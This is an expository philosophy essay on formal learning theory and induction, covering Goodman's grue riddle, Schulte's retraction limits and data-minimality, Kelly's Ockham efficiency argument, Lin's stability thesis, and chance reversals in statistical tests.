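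This argument distinguishes the hypotheses by whether evidence can refute all their rivals, not by any defect in the word "grue". However many green emeralds someone has seen, "all emeralds are green" has rivals that fit the evidence equally well, namely the grue hypotheses with later switching times. If all emeralds are grue(5), by contrast, the fifth emerald refutes every rival, so only "all emeralds are green" requires an inductive leap.

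Changing the vocabulary does not affect this. An emerald is "bleen" if it is blue before the switching time or green from then on. Someone who thinks in terms of grue and bleen would state the natural rule's answer as "grue before the switching time and bleen afterwards". This is longer, but the same observations refute it, so the same argument supports it.

### When to answer

A limit on retractions determines which generalization an inquirer may make, but not when. After a million black ravens, a method that minimizes its worst-case number of retractions may answer "all ravens are black" or "no answer yet". It could wait until the three-billionth raven to generalize and still never retract more than once. It could also go on answering "all ravens are black" for a thousand ravens after the first white one, because giving up a refuted answer counts as one retraction whether it happens late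 or at once.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy therefore goes too far when it concludes that convergence and stable belief together leave only one method for a given problem. The theorem behind this conclusion explicitly allows a method to withhold its answer.

To rule out these delays, Schulte adds speed as a criterion. One method beats another on speed if it settles on the right answer at least as soon in every world and sooner in some world. A reliable method is *data-minimal* if no other reliable method beats it on speed.

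Schulte (2001), in *The Logic of Reliable and Efficient Inquiry*, proved that a reliable method is data-minimal exactly when, at each stage, it would keep its current answer forever in some possible world compatible with the evidence.

A data-minimal method must pass the test because a method that fails it could settle sooner in some world without settling later in any other. If a method fails the test at some stage, then in a world where it later settles, there is a last stage before it starts to give an answer that it might keep. Giving that answer one observation earlier would speed it up in some world. The change would not delay it anywhere, because at that stage the method had not yet settled in any world.

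Conversely, suppose that M passes the test and that a rival settles sooner in some world. At some stage after the rival has settled there, M still gives a different answer. Because M passes the test, there is another world, with the same evidence so far, in which that answer is right and M keeps it. The rival is still wrong at that stage in the second world, so M settles sooner there, and neither method beats the other.

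"No answer yet" always fails the test, because a reliable method eventually gives it up. An answer that the evidence has refuted also fails. For the ravens, this leaves one method for each number k, which answers "some raven is not black" after each of the first k black ravens, then "all ravens are black" unless a white one appears. The bold method has k = 0, and the method in the table's last column has k = 1,000,000.

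We cannot choose among these methods by speed alone, because the table shows that the bold method settles sooner than its rival only in the all-black world. But every method with k of 1 or more may have to retract twice, so the limit on retractions rules out all but the bold method. It is the only reliable and data-minimal method that minimizes the worst-case number of retractions.

Schulte states this result for his question about whether a certain particle exists: a physicist should answer no until an experiment detects it. He and Kevin Kelly proved that the natural rule is also the only one that meets all three conditions in Goodman's riddle. Anyone who shares these aims and takes only those hypotheses seriously must now predict that emeralds will be green.

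### Conflicts between speed and stability

The two aims sometimes conflict. Suppose there is only one grue hypothesis, with switching time t. An inquirer who waits for emerald t never has to retract an answer, but a data-minimal method must answer at once, and emerald t may refute whichever answer it gives. Waiting does little harm if emerald t arrives tomorrow, but Schulte remarks that twenty years may seem too long, and he leaves the choice to the inquirer.

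With several switching times, the last one causes a different problem. Suppose the inquirer takes seriously every switching time from 1 to 100. Schulte proved that exactly two reliable and data-minimal rules retract at most once. One is the natural rule, and the other answers "all emeralds are grue(100)" until the evidence refutes it. If a blue emerald appears before number 100, or if number 100 is green, the second rule retracts once, and the question is then settled. So after fifty green emeralds, someone who predicts that emerald 100 will be blue meets both aims just as well as someone who predicts green.

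The natural rule is uniquely best only when there is no last switching time. The uniqueness result would therefore not hold for an inquirer who considered only switches that people could live to see.

Waiting can also prevent a retraction in more practical problems. In *Mind Change Efficient Learning*, Luo and Schulte discuss an algorithm by Angluin for learning patterns. In these patterns, x stands for any string of one or more symbols. Among strings of two or more symbols, the pattern 1x covers all that begin with 1, and x0 covers all that end with 0. The pattern x covers every string.

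Suppose the learner first sees 10, which fits all three patterns. Angluin's algorithm chooses one of the most specific, say 1x. If the next string is 00, it changes to x0, and if 11 follows, it changes to x, its second retraction. A learner that also sees 10 first but gives no answer until a string rules out 1x or x0 needs at most one retraction.

### How many retractions does a question require?

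A procedure of elimination shows how many retractions a question requires. It uses the notion of a verifiable hypothesis, one that the evidence will eventually entail if it is true:

- Stage 0: remove every verifiable hypothesis.
- Stage 1: suppose that one of the remaining hypotheses is true, and remove those that are verifiable on this supposition.
- Later stages: repeat until no hypotheses remain, or until none of those that remain is verifiable.

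The *simplicity rank* of a hypothesis is the number of the stage that removes it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the theorem that some reliable method needs at most n retractions if and only if the procedure removes every hypothesis by the end of stage n.

For the ravens, stage 0 removes "some raven is not black". That leaves only "all ravens are black", which is trivially verifiable once it has no rivals, so stage 1 removes it. In Goodman's riddle, stage 0 removes every grue hypothesis and stage 1 removes "all emeralds are green". Both questions therefore require one retraction.

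Now suppose an ornithologist knows that there are at most two white ravens and wants to know how many there are. Stage 0 removes "two", because seeing two white ravens would prove it. Stage 1 removes "one" and stage 2 removes "none". The ornithologist may therefore need two retractions, but will never need more if the answer is always the number of white ravens seen so far.

The ranks give an upper limit on changes of mind because a method can answer at each stage with the highest-ranked hypothesis that fits the evidence. It then retracts only when the evidence refutes that hypothesis, and its next answer always has a lower rank. If several hypotheses share the highest rank, as 1x and x0 do after the string 10, the method can wait until the evidence leaves only one of them.

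The procedure needs some care when a single answer covers different cases. Schulte notes that answering whether there are exactly three kinds of something requires two retractions, because the answer may have to go from "no" to "yes" when the third kind turns up and back to "no" if a fourth does. But "no" covers both "fewer than three" and "more than three", and only the second is verifiable. If we separate these cases, the procedure correctly removes "more than three" at stage 0, "exactly three" at stage 1 and "fewer than three" at stage 2. Schulte's general theorem avoids the difficulty because it is stated in terms of individual data streams instead of hypotheses.

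In a larger example, from particle physics, physicists propose conservation laws, such as the conservation of electric charge, to explain why certain reactions between particles never occur. Because of the form of these laws, some observed reactions imply that others are possible. The encyclopedia describes a method that allows the observed reactions and those they imply, and forbids all others. Whenever experimenters observe a reaction it has forbidden, the method must give up at least one independent law. With n kinds of particle there are at most n independent laws, so the method retracts at most n times. On the known data, its laws make the same predictions as the ones physicists have adopted.

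In that example, the highest-ranked hypothesis has the most independent laws, while in causal inference it has the fewest direct causal links. Learning theorists regard a higher rank as greater simplicity, so minimizing the maximum number of retractions yields a version of Ockham's razor, although Kelly's own account of the razor focuses on reversals from a true answer to a false one.

### A hierarchy of standards

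Schulte arranges these standards by how much they require of a question. The table runs from the most demanding to the least.

| What some reliable method can achieve | When it is possible | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Settling by a fixed deadline | The evidence settles the question by a known time | Are all emeralds green or grue(100)? |
| No retractions | The evidence eventually settles the question | Which emerald is the first blue one, if there must be one? |
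| At most one retraction | Elimination ends by stage 1 | Are all ravens black? |
| At most two retractions | Elimination ends by stage 2 | How many white ravens are there, if at most two? |
| Data-minimality | Some reliable method exists | Are all but finitely many swans white, or black? |

The table could have another row for each larger number of retractions. Any question that meets one of these standards also meets all the less demanding ones. Questions that involve induction cannot meet the first two, which require the evidence to settle the question. Data-minimality can always be achieved but constrains methods little by itself. The limits on retractions are useful because they lie between these extremes, allowing generalizations while still favouring some over others.

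Schulte proved that a reliable method can keep its number of wrong answers below a fixed limit only if the evidence is bound to settle the question. This rules out a limit on errors in the raven problem, though such a limit might seem more natural than one on changes of mind. A reliable method that sees only black ravens eventually settles on "all ravens are black" and repeats that answer after each further black raven. A white raven can still appear after any number of these observations, and if it does, all those answers were wrong.

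A limit on retractions therefore doesn't restrict how long a method may be wrong. If the first white raven is number 1,000,001, the bold method gives a million wrong answers and retracts once. Someone who acts on those answers may care much more about the errors than about the retraction.

### Questions with no finite limit

For some questions, no reliable method has a maximum number of retractions, so the minimax criterion cannot be used to compare them. One such question is whether all but finitely many swans are white or all but finitely many are black. An opponent can show white swans until the method answers "white", then black ones until it answers "black", and repeat this any number of times before letting one colour continue forever. Schulte gives another example, the question of whether matter is only finitely divisible.

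The short-run problem returns. Suppose a method starts with the answer "white" and switches only after 1,000,001 swans of the other colour in a row. It is reliable, because from some point on all swans have the same colour. It is also data-minimal, because it keeps its current answer forever if all later swans have that colour. Yet after a million black swans and no white ones, its answer is still that all but finitely many swans are white.

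Reichenbach's question has the same difficulty. If an inquirer assumes only that the frequency of heads has a limit, an opponent can drive any convergent rule's estimates from near 0 to near 1 and back as many times as the opponent likes. Counting changes of mind therefore gives no reason to prefer 0.60 to 0.90 after 60 heads in 100 tosses.

Learning theorists can still compare some of these questions with *ordinals*, numbers that continue the counting sequence beyond all the finite ones. Suppose a learner sees, in any order, all the whole numbers from some starting number upwards, and has to identify the starting number. The natural method guesses the smallest number seen so far. No finite limit can be set on its retractions before the first observation. But if the first number it sees is 5, it can retract at most five times, on seeing 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0.

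A limit of ω, the first ordinal after all the finite numbers, lets the learner wait for some evidence before setting a finite limit on its changes of mind. Larger ordinals let it revise that finite limit later. *Ordinal mind change complexity of language identification* (1997) explains that the measure reflects how far a learner must keep revising its estimate of the changes still to come.

A learner can respect the bound ω and still retract more often than necessary. After seeing a 5, it might retract a hundred times, provided it announced a limit of at least a hundred. Luo and Schulte therefore require a method to minimize retractions anew as evidence comes in, which limits the learner to five. They also report that identifying a language known to be finite has no ordinal bound, although it is easy to do in the limit. There is no bound because the evidence never limits how many more strings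 the language may contain.

### Which hypotheses should an inquirer take seriously?

In 2000 the philosopher David Chart published a version of Goodman's riddle in which Schulte's criteria select "all emeralds are grue" after a sample of green emeralds. It includes hypotheses on which emeralds are green at first, then blue for a while, then green forever.

Exchanging the two vocabularies produces one such riddle. If the switching time is emerald 101, "grue" means green for the first hundred emeralds and blue after that, and "bleen" means the reverse. In the original riddle, the emeralds were either green throughout or changed once to blue. In the new one, they are either grue throughout or change once to bleen. A change to bleen at emerald 101 makes them green throughout. A change at emerald 151 makes them green up to number 100, blue from 101 to 150, and green from then on.

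Schulte's argument now applies with "grue" in place of "green" and "bleen" in place of "blue". The first bleen emerald would settle whether all emeralds are grue, but no number of grue ones can, because the next may be bleen. So the only reliable and data-minimal method that minimizes the worst-case number of retractions is to answer "all emeralds are grue" until a bleen one appears. After fifty green emeralds, someone using this method predicts fifty more green ones and then blue ones forever.

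This is consistent with the claim that translation makes no difference, because the verdict is the same in either vocabulary once the inquirer has fixed the set of possible data streams. But "at most one change of colour" describes a different set of streams depending on whether the colours are green and blue or grue and bleen. Schulte also analysed a riddle that allows up to n changes between green and blue, and his criteria again favour "all emeralds are green". If the riddle instead allows up to n changes between grue and bleen, the same criteria favour "all emeralds are grue".

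Chart concluded that Schulte's approach does not solve Goodman's problem. In *What To Believe and What To Take Seriously*, Schulte accepts that Chart's construction is correct but draws a different conclusion. Confirmation theorists looked for a relation between a hypothesis and the evidence alone, but Schulte thinks a good inference also depends on the alternatives and on the inquirer's background knowledge and aims. His theory tells an inquirer which hypothesis to choose from a given set, and he takes Chart's construction as proof that the theory has no bias towards green. He treats the choice of which hypotheses belong in the set as a separate question and does not try to answer it.

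The distinction is fair, and most inquirers do have more than one serious hypothesis to choose from. But Goodman's puzzle was partly about why nobody takes grue emeralds seriously, and Chart is right that the theory doesn't help with that. The theory does change what someone who predicts blue emeralds has to defend. If convergence were the only standard, they could accept the same possibilities as everyone else and still predict blue after any number of green emeralds. If they also accept Schulte's aims, they need a reason to consider a different set of possibilities. Schulte mentions simplicity, suitability for testing, aesthetic appeal and historical context as possible reasons, without endorsing any of them.

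## Does avoiding reversals justify a preference for simpler theories?

Schulte mentioned simplicity as a possible reason for taking a hypothesis seriously. Scientists also use it to choose among the hypotheses they already take seriously. Philosophers call the preference for the simplest theory that fits the evidence *Ockham's razor*. Since the early 2000s, Kelly has argued that people who follow the razor reach the truth with the fewest reversals, even if the truth is complex.

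### A bias that carries no information

In *Learning, Simplicity, Truth, and Misinformation*, Kelly (2005) compares the razor to a thermometer with no mercury. We can learn the temperature from a working thermometer because its reading changes with the temperature. But the razor favours the simple theory however complex the truth is, so being favoured by the razor is no sign that a theory is true.

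One common defence of the razor uses probabilities. Suppose that either all emeralds are green or all are grue, with a switching time between 1 and 100. Someone gives "all emeralds are green" a probability of 1/2 and divides the other half equally among the hundred grue hypotheses. After 99 green emeralds, only "green" and "grue(100)" remain, and "green" is a hundred times as probable. Kelly replies to such arguments that the simple hypothesis had this advantage from the start, because each complex possibility began with a much lower probability. If all 101 hypotheses had started with equal probabilities, the remaining two would still be equally probable.

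Another defence is that simple models often predict better, because a model with many adjustable parameters tends to fit noise in the sample. Kelly accepts this, but notes that for the same reason someone might prefer an oversimplified model to a complex one they knew to be true. Better prediction is therefore no reason to think the simple model is true.

Converging to the truth also doesn't justify a preference for simpler theories, because people with almost any other bias converge too. Kelly says that crediting Ockham's razor for this convergence is like saying that a flat tyre helps you get to work because you can fix it.

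*An Order-Theoretic Characterization of Consistent Inductive Inference* (Lu 2026) shows how little convergence requires. In its setting, a learner predicts whether each item has some property and then finds out, and one fixed but unknown rule determines the answers. Lu proves that a learner can be sure of making only finitely many errors exactly when all finite records of observations can be put in a suitable order. The learner then selects the part of its record that comes first in this order and predicts from that part alone. Every error forces it to select a part that comes earlier, which can happen only finitely many times for any one rule.

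For example, suppose that birds are numbered and only finitely many are white. One suitable order leads the learner to predict that the only white birds are the white ones it has already seen. Another leads to the same predictions, except that the learner expects bird 1,000,001 to be white until it sees that bird. With either order, the learner makes finitely many errors. Lu notes that the theorem doesn't determine what counts as simple or guarantee the fewest revisions. So although some order of preference achieves convergence whenever convergence is possible, a defender of the razor has to argue for a particular order.

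### One reversal too many

Kelly looks for a standard stronger than convergence but weaker than a guarantee that the simple theory is true. According to *Realism, rhetoric, and reliability*, Carnap had suggested in 1945 that the right notion of reliability lies between the two. Kelly proposes counting changes of mind, as Schulte does, but in a way that also works for questions with no overall limit on the number of changes.

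Suppose an ornithologist assumes that only finitely many ravens are white and wants to know how many. The natural method answers with the number of white ravens seen so far. An opponent can make any reliable method retract any finite number of times, by waiting until the method settles on the current number and then showing another white raven. Comparing worst-case retractions over all worlds therefore doesn't distinguish between reliable methods.

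Kelly therefore compares worst cases among equally complex worlds, which here means worlds with the same number of white ravens. If there are k white ravens, the natural method retracts at most k times, and an opponent can force k retractions from any reliable method. Suppose someone answers "one" after seeing only black ravens. The opponent can show more black ravens until this person changes the answer to "none", and then force k further retractions with k white ravens, so the worst case is k + 1 retractions for every k. This is worse than the natural method even if there is exactly one white raven, as the person guessed, because they may go from "one" to "none" and back to "one".

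Kelly wrote in 2004 that ignoring Ockham's razor "opens you to a needless, extra U-turn or reversal in opinion" (quoted in Fitzpatrick 2013, *Kelly on Ockham's Razor and Truth-Finding Efficiency*). This reversal is in addition to those that even the best method would need if the same answer were true. Kelly also defines simplicity by the structure of the question, so it does not depend on vocabulary.

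The argument concerns only worst cases. If the second raven is white, the person who guessed "one" makes one fewer retraction than someone using the natural method. Kelly makes no claim about the expected number of retractions. In the LessWrong discussion *Kevin T. Kelly's Ockham Efficiency Theorem*, one commenter objected that the rules of the game and a maximally hostile Nature seem designed to make the razor optimal. The reply was that the razor works in the sense of being efficient in the worst case, and that Kelly shows this without assuming that simple theories are more probable.

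That describes the theorem fairly, but the result also depends on how we group the worlds. If we grouped them by when the first white raven appears, the natural method would do worse than the guess of "one" in the group where the second raven is the first white one. Kelly's grouping has a better rationale, because the ornithologist asked how many white ravens there are, not when they will appear. Still, someone with good reason to expect an early white raven could reasonably ignore the worst case.

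### Giving up a true answer

Counting every retraction treats a change from a false answer to the true one the same as a change from true to false. *Theory Choice, Theory Change, and Inductive Truth-Conduciveness* (Genin and Kelly 2015) instead studies methods that avoid *cycles*, in which a scientist replaces an answer with an incompatible one and later returns to it. Cycles matter because a reliable method that gives up a true answer for a false one must eventually return to the true one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the change from true to false *regressive*. It links the aim of avoiding such changes to the view that a true belief counts as knowledge only if no further evidence would lead the believer to abandon it.

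The method that denies that all ravens are black through the first million black ravens can make a regressive change. If the first white raven is number 1,000,002, the method gives up its true answer, that some raven is not black, after raven 1,000,001 and has to return to it one raven later. The bold method never makes such a change, because it retracts an answer only when a white raven has refuted it.

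To generalize this, Genin and Kelly order hypotheses by which evidence could separate them. For incompatible hypotheses P and Q,

P ≺ Q if and only if Q will never be refuted if P is true.

They then call P simpler than Q. "All ravens are black" is simpler than "some raven is not black", because no number of black ravens refutes the second hypothesis, while one white raven refutes the first. Similarly, a straight line is simpler than a curve. If measurements are never perfectly precise, any finite set of them that fits a line also fits a slightly bent curve, but enough sufficiently precise measurements of a curve will rule out every line.

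The theorem is that a reliable method without cycles never adopts a hypothesis while a simpler one still fits the evidence. To see why, suppose that someone adopts Q while P ≺ Q and P is still possible:

1. Let the evidence continue as it would if P were true. A reliable inquirer must eventually replace Q with P.
2. Because P is simpler, the evidence has still not refuted Q. Let it continue from here as it would if Q were true. The inquirer must eventually return to Q.

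In the resulting world, Q was true all along, so the inquirer gave up a true answer for a false one. The raven argument is a special case of this one. Genin and Kelly give an equivalent form of the razor that says to adopt only answers that further evidence would refute if they were false.

They also connect the razor to a rule about changing one's mind. Suppose a method's answers always fit the evidence and it converges to the truth. Then it avoids cycles if and only if it never replaces an answer with an incompatible one unless new evidence has refuted the old one. Many people would accept this rule without thinking about simplicity, and those who follow it reliably must also obey the razor.

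### Why the weaker criterion permits grue

In Goodman's riddle, a limit on all retractions forbids the answer "all emeralds are grue(5)" after two green emeralds, but the ban on regressive changes permits it. Suppose the inquirer gives that answer, switches to "all emeralds are green" when the fifth emerald is green, and switches to "all emeralds are grue(13)" when the thirteenth is blue. The inquirer has retracted two answers, but both were false and the inquirer never returned to either. The encyclopedia points out that someone could adopt any number of grue hypotheses this way, provided that once they adopt "all emeralds are green", they abandon it only if a blue emerald refutes it.

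The difference comes from how the hypotheses are ordered. Five green emeralds refute "grue(5)", so "all emeralds are green" is not simpler than "grue(5)" in Genin and Kelly's sense. But the elimination procedure ranks the green hypothesis above every grue hypothesis.

The criterion does not allow the less specific answer "all emeralds are grue(t) for some t". If all emeralds are green, no evidence will ever refute that answer, so the green hypothesis is simpler. In the same sequence of emeralds, an inquirer who gave that answer would give up a truth and later return to it. So the criterion permits the answer "grue(5)", which implies that not all emeralds are green, but not the weaker answer that not all are green.

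This odd result shows how much depends on the wording of the question. If we ask only whether all emeralds are green, the problem has the same structure as the raven problem, and nobody may answer "no" after seeing only green emeralds. If we ask which colour hypothesis is true, "grue(5)" becomes acceptable. The encyclopedia says that avoiding regressive changes is the more important aim, so the rules that follow from it carry more force, though there are fewer of them. The rule against grue, which was Schulte's main achievement, is not one of them.

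*Realism, rhetoric, and reliability* describes how to recover some of the lost constraints by minimizing reversals of any kind. An inquirer who does this must wait when there are several simplest hypotheses. For example, Luo and Schulte's pattern learner can choose 1x at once without risking a cycle, but it must wait to rule out an unnecessary reversal.

For some questions, such as the one about swans, every reliable method risks cycles. No evidence can refute either of the two swan hypotheses, so each counts as simpler than the other. The theorem then implies that an inquirer who avoids cycles can never adopt either one.

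### How a rule about two times becomes a rule about now

Lin's result for the ravens needs only one condition besides convergence. A method has *stability* if, in every possible world, it never gives up the true answer once it has given it. This is slightly stricter than avoiding regressive changes, because a method also violates it if it switches from a true answer to "no answer yet". The bold method converges and has stability. Lin proves that no method with both properties ever answers "some raven is not black" after seeing only black ravens.

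Lin uses an imagined party guest to explain how a long-run aim can have consequences for today. The guest may drink or drive but not both, and she must drive, so she must not drink. The ornithologist is in a similar position. Stability forbids denying now that all ravens are black and then accepting it after seeing more black ravens, because the denial might have been true. Convergence requires accepting it eventually if only black ravens appear, so the ornithologist must not deny it now.

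This reasoning is valid, but it would also work with a foolish condition in place of stability. Suppose someone insisted on denying every generalization a hundred times before accepting it. If all ravens are black, convergence would require them to accept that generalization eventually, so they would first have to deny it a hundred times. Convergence gives the linking condition consequences in the short run, but the preference for induction comes from the choice of condition.

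Lin chooses stability because of a general thesis that a method is justified only if it meets the highest standard of convergence that any method can meet for the question at hand. Lin (2024), in *Unified Inductive Logic*, condenses this to the slogan "strive for the highest achievable". For the ravens, Lin ranks uniform convergence first, then pointwise convergence with stability, then pointwise convergence alone. No method achieves the first, but the bold method achieves the second, so by Lin's thesis a method that achieves only the third is not justified.

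This answers the short-run problem by denying that convergence is the only standard for methods of inquiry. Inquirers have no reason to settle for convergence if they can achieve more. But stability, like a limit on retractions, does not determine when to generalize.

### White ravens that stay hidden

In the hard raven problem, a white raven may stay hidden forever, so no method converges in every world. In the 2022 paper, Lin asks what a method can still achieve and considers nine standards, each pairing one of three requirements about where a method converges with one of three about how it converges.

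The strictest requirement on where a method converges is that it converge in every world, and the weakest is that it converge in almost every world. Among the worlds where a given hypothesis is true, a set is *negligible* if, whatever the evidence so far, some further evidence compatible with the hypothesis would rule out the whole set. For example, among the worlds that contain a white raven, those where it stays hidden forever are negligible, because seeing a white raven would rule them all out. A method converges almost everywhere if, for each hypothesis, it fails to converge in at most a negligible set of the worlds where that hypothesis is true.

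The bold method passes because it fails only when a white raven stays hidden. Someone who sees only black ravens and concludes that a white one is hidden does not pass. They reach the truth in the hidden-raven worlds but fail in every world where all ravens are black, and the test allows failure in only a negligible part of those worlds. The sceptical method fails in the all-black worlds too.

The intermediate requirement adds that no other method converges in all the same worlds and in others too. Lin considers three options for how a method converges: no restriction, stability, and the stricter standard of never giving a false answer. Lin proves that methods for the hard problem can achieve exactly four of the nine combinations. The highest of the four is stable convergence almost everywhere, in a set of worlds that no other method can extend. Only methods that generalize from black ravens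 to all ravens achieve it. Lin also proves that, for any question, a method that converges stably almost everywhere must obey a version of Ockham's razor.

The result supports a conclusion about every raven, including those nobody will observe. But a "negligible" possibility can still be probable. Someone might think it 90% likely that a white raven is hidden where nobody will look. Observing black ravens would never change the odds between this possibility and "all ravens are black", because both fit the same observations. Lin also applies the thesis to probabilities, and argues that the best inquirers start with odds that favour "all ravens are black". But a person who starts at 90% would have no reason to change those odds until they accepted Lin's definition of "almost everywhere".

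### Who ranks the standards?

Lin calls the choice of standards and their ranking the two "moving parts" of the theory, and says that learning theorists might disagree about both. In the 2022 argument, the ranking is an explicit premise. One standard is higher than another if any method that meets the first also meets the second. This is hard to dispute when two standards are related in this way, but many pairs are not.

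Speed and stability, for example, conflict in the riddle with a single grue hypothesis. A method that waits for emerald t never gives a false answer, so it meets the highest of Lin's nine standards, but it is not data-minimal. Lin's ranking therefore favors withholding an answer until emerald t, even if that is twenty years away, although neither standard implies the other.

One could also invent a standard that favours counterinduction. For example, we might require a method to converge and, whenever a white raven appears among the first million, to be right from the first raven onwards. The method that denies that all ravens are black for the first million ravens meets this standard. The standard is stronger than convergence alone and incompatible with stability. Lin can reply that it was made to suit one answer and one number, whereas stability treats all answers alike and applies to any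 question. That seems a good reason to prefer stability, but it is a judgment about which standards are worth having and does not follow from the theorems. Lin's thesis also applies only where there is a single highest achievable standard, so it cannot be used to choose a method if both of these standards are on the list.

### Why should reversals matter to someone who wants the truth?

Changing one's mind has practical drawbacks, such as having to rewrite textbooks, but these are not reasons to think a theory true. According to Fitzpatrick, Kelly replies that avoiding reversals also helps people reach true beliefs quickly and keep them. A theory's ease of understanding has no such connection with truth.

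The connection is weaker than this suggests. In the world where the first white raven is number 1,000,002, the bold method gives 1,000,001 wrong answers and makes no regressive change. The method that denies the generalization for a million ravens gives one wrong answer and makes one regressive change. By the standards of Genin and Kelly and of Lin, the second method is at fault, although it gives a million fewer wrong answers in this world. In the all-black world, the second method is wrong a million times and the bold method is never wrong.

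So these standards reward methods for keeping the truth rather than for having it as often as possible. Their defenders can answer that a method can sometimes rule out regressive changes altogether, whereas Schulte proved that no reliable method can limit its number of wrong answers when a question requires induction. An inquirer who wants a guarantee has to choose one that a method can provide. This is a reason to adopt these standards for want of better ones, much like Reichenbach's reason for using the straight rule.

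### Does efficiency give a reason to believe the simple theory now?

Fitzpatrick grants that efficiency may be an epistemic aim, but objects that it gives no reason for confidence in predictions. Passengers board an aircraft because engineers trust accepted aerodynamics. A grue-like rival theory agrees with all the evidence so far but predicts that aircraft will start falling out of the sky tomorrow. If we prefer the accepted theory only because it is simpler, and prefer simplicity only because it minimizes changes of theory, then passengers have no reason to believe the accepted theory's prediction about tomorrow's flight over the rival's. Salmon had made a similar objection to Popper, who gave reasons for preferring well-tested theories but none for relying on their predictions.

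Kelly does want scientists to believe the theories they select, because a scientist who never commits to a theory never arrives at a true belief, and one who only conjectures the theory at first takes longer to arrive at one. *Topological Semantics for Common Inductive Knowledge* (2026) goes further and uses the norm of minimizing changes of mind to explain what it is to have inductive reason to believe something. On its account, a person should believe a proposition on given evidence only if doing so is part of a method that follows this norm.

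Neither proposal helps the passenger, who wants to know whether the aircraft will stay up and may not care how often engineers will revise their theories. *A close shave with realism* accepts that the simplest theory may be misleading in the short run, even though preferring it is necessary for efficient convergence.

Fitzpatrick considers two replies. The first is that nobody has solved Hume's problem, so it is unreasonable to ask for more than efficiency. He agrees that nobody has an adequate theory of inductive support. But he argues that prediction is so central to science that an account which leaves us with no confidence in any prediction has not justified science's methods. The second reply is that an inquirer could get degrees of confidence from probabilities chosen to make convergence efficient. Fitzpatrick answers that such probabilities would be justified only as a means to long-run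 efficiency, so a 99% probability chosen for that purpose is no evidence that the aircraft will fly.

The objection succeeds against the claim that efficiency is all we need to justify science, but it leaves Kelly's theorem intact. An ornithologist who wants to answer a standing question, and to keep the answer once it is right, has a reason to answer "all ravens are black". That reason does not extend to a bet on the next raven, because betting requires some view of how likely a white one is. Fitzpatrick mentions a suggestion by the philosopher Elliott Sober that could narrow this gap: what looks like a preference for simplicity is often reliance on background knowledge. Engineers know a lot about metals, air and engines that counts against a sudden change tomorrow. But that knowledge also comes from past observations, so relying on it for tomorrow's flight raises Hume's question again.

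## What becomes of these standards when the evidence is random?

Sober also doubted that the arguments of Schulte and Kelly apply to hypotheses about chances. A white raven refutes "all ravens are black", but no finite run of tosses refutes the hypothesis that a coin has a 90% chance of landing heads. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that even a million tails in a row are logically consistent with it.

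An endless run would not settle the matter either. Lin imagines an inquirer who asks whether a coin is fair and assumes only that the tosses are independent, with a constant chance of heads. The coin could land heads every time in a possible world where it is fair and in one where it is biased. As in the hard raven problem, the same evidence fits both worlds, so no method is reliable. The limits on retractions applied only to reliable methods, so they give no guidance here.

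### A high chance of the right answer

Statisticians ask for less. A method is *statistically consistent* if its chance of giving the right answer approaches 1 as the sample grows, whatever the true chances are. For a coin whose chance of heads is p, this means

∀p ∀t < 1 ∃n ∀m ≥ n: Pₚ(the method is right after m tosses) > t

If the question is what the coin's bias is, even this standard cannot be met. There are more possible biases than finite records of tosses, so no method can give every possible bias as an estimate. Consistency for estimates therefore requires only a high chance of coming within any chosen margin of the truth. Lin finds this standard in Peirce's 1878 paper on drawing balls from an urn, and says that the statistician Ronald Fisher popularized it in the 1920s. Statisticians now treat it as a minimum requirement for a respectable method.

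One consistent method for judging whether a coin is fair is to answer "fair" after n tosses if the share of heads is within 1/n^(1/4) of one half, and "biased" otherwise. The margin is 0.1 after 10,000 tosses and 0.01 after 100 million. It shrinks so slowly that a fair coin's share of heads will very probably stay inside it. If the chance of heads is 0.6, the share will very probably be outside the margin after well over 10,000 tosses, but if the chance is 0.51, this takes more than 100 million. Convergence is again pointwise, because no single number of tosses is enough for every possible bias.

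The short-run problem also returns, since someone following a consistent method can still call the coin fair after a million heads in a row.

### When more data lowers the chance of being right

Stability helped with the ravens, but a run of bad luck with a coin can make any sensible method give up a true answer. Genin's *The Topology of Statistical Inquiry* (2018) therefore examines how a method's chance of being right changes as the sample grows. The Stanford Encyclopedia calls a drop in this chance a *chance reversal*.

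Standard statistical tests are prone to such reversals. Suppose someone tests whether a coin is biased towards heads at the 5% level. They announce a bias if the number of heads reaches a threshold, and otherwise give no answer. The threshold is the lowest number that a fair coin would reach at most 5% of the time. The table gives the results for small samples.

| Tosses | Heads required | Chance of announcing a bias if the coin is fair | Chance of announcing it if the chance of heads is 0.9 |
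|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 0.031 | 0.590 |
| 6 | 6 | 0.016 | 0.531 |
| 7 | 7 | 0.008 | 0.478 |
| 8 | 7 | 0.035 | 0.813 |

With five tosses, the test detects the bias only if all are heads, which has a chance of 0.9⁵, or 0.590. With six or seven tosses, all must still be heads, because allowing one tail would raise the chance of a false alarm above 5%. Seven heads in a row are less likely than five, so the chance of detecting the bias falls, and someone who has made seven tosses would do better to ignore the last two. With eight tosses the test can allow one tail, and the chance rises to 0.9⁸ + 8 × 0.9⁷ × 0.1, or 0.813. It then falls to 0.736 by the tenth toss and rises to 0.910 at the eleventh.

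The same thing can happen in larger studies. Genin's *Dissertation Abstract* describes researchers who plan to test a migraine drug on 100 patients, with a better than even chance of detecting its benefit if it has one. A proposed repeat with 150 patients, using the same method, would have only a 40% chance of detecting the benefit. The first finding may well be true, but the larger study will probably fail to replicate it. The statisticians Michael Chernick and Christine Liu described the saw-toothed pattern in 2002, and others have raised the problem in vaccine studies and consumer safety regulation.

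### How far can a method avoid reversals?

No consistent method for deciding whether a coin is fair can entirely avoid drops in its chance of giving the right answer. Suppose a consistent method has a 4% chance of answering "biased" after 100 tosses of a fair coin. Because the method is consistent, this chance must eventually drop, say to below 1% after 10,000 tosses. If another coin's bias is slight enough, the chances of any result in 10,000 tosses are almost the same as for a fair coin. "Biased" is the right answer for this second coin, but the method's chance of giving it also falls from about 4% to below 1%.

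That fall is small, and Genin proves that in many problems an inquirer can keep every fall as small as they like. Genin calls a consistent method *α-progressive* if its chance of being right never falls by more than α from one sample size to any larger one. This is stricter than the condition in the Stanford Encyclopedia, which limits only the fall from one additional observation. In the coin test, no single toss lowers the chance of detecting the 0.9 bias by more than 0.06, but two tosses together lower it by 0.112.

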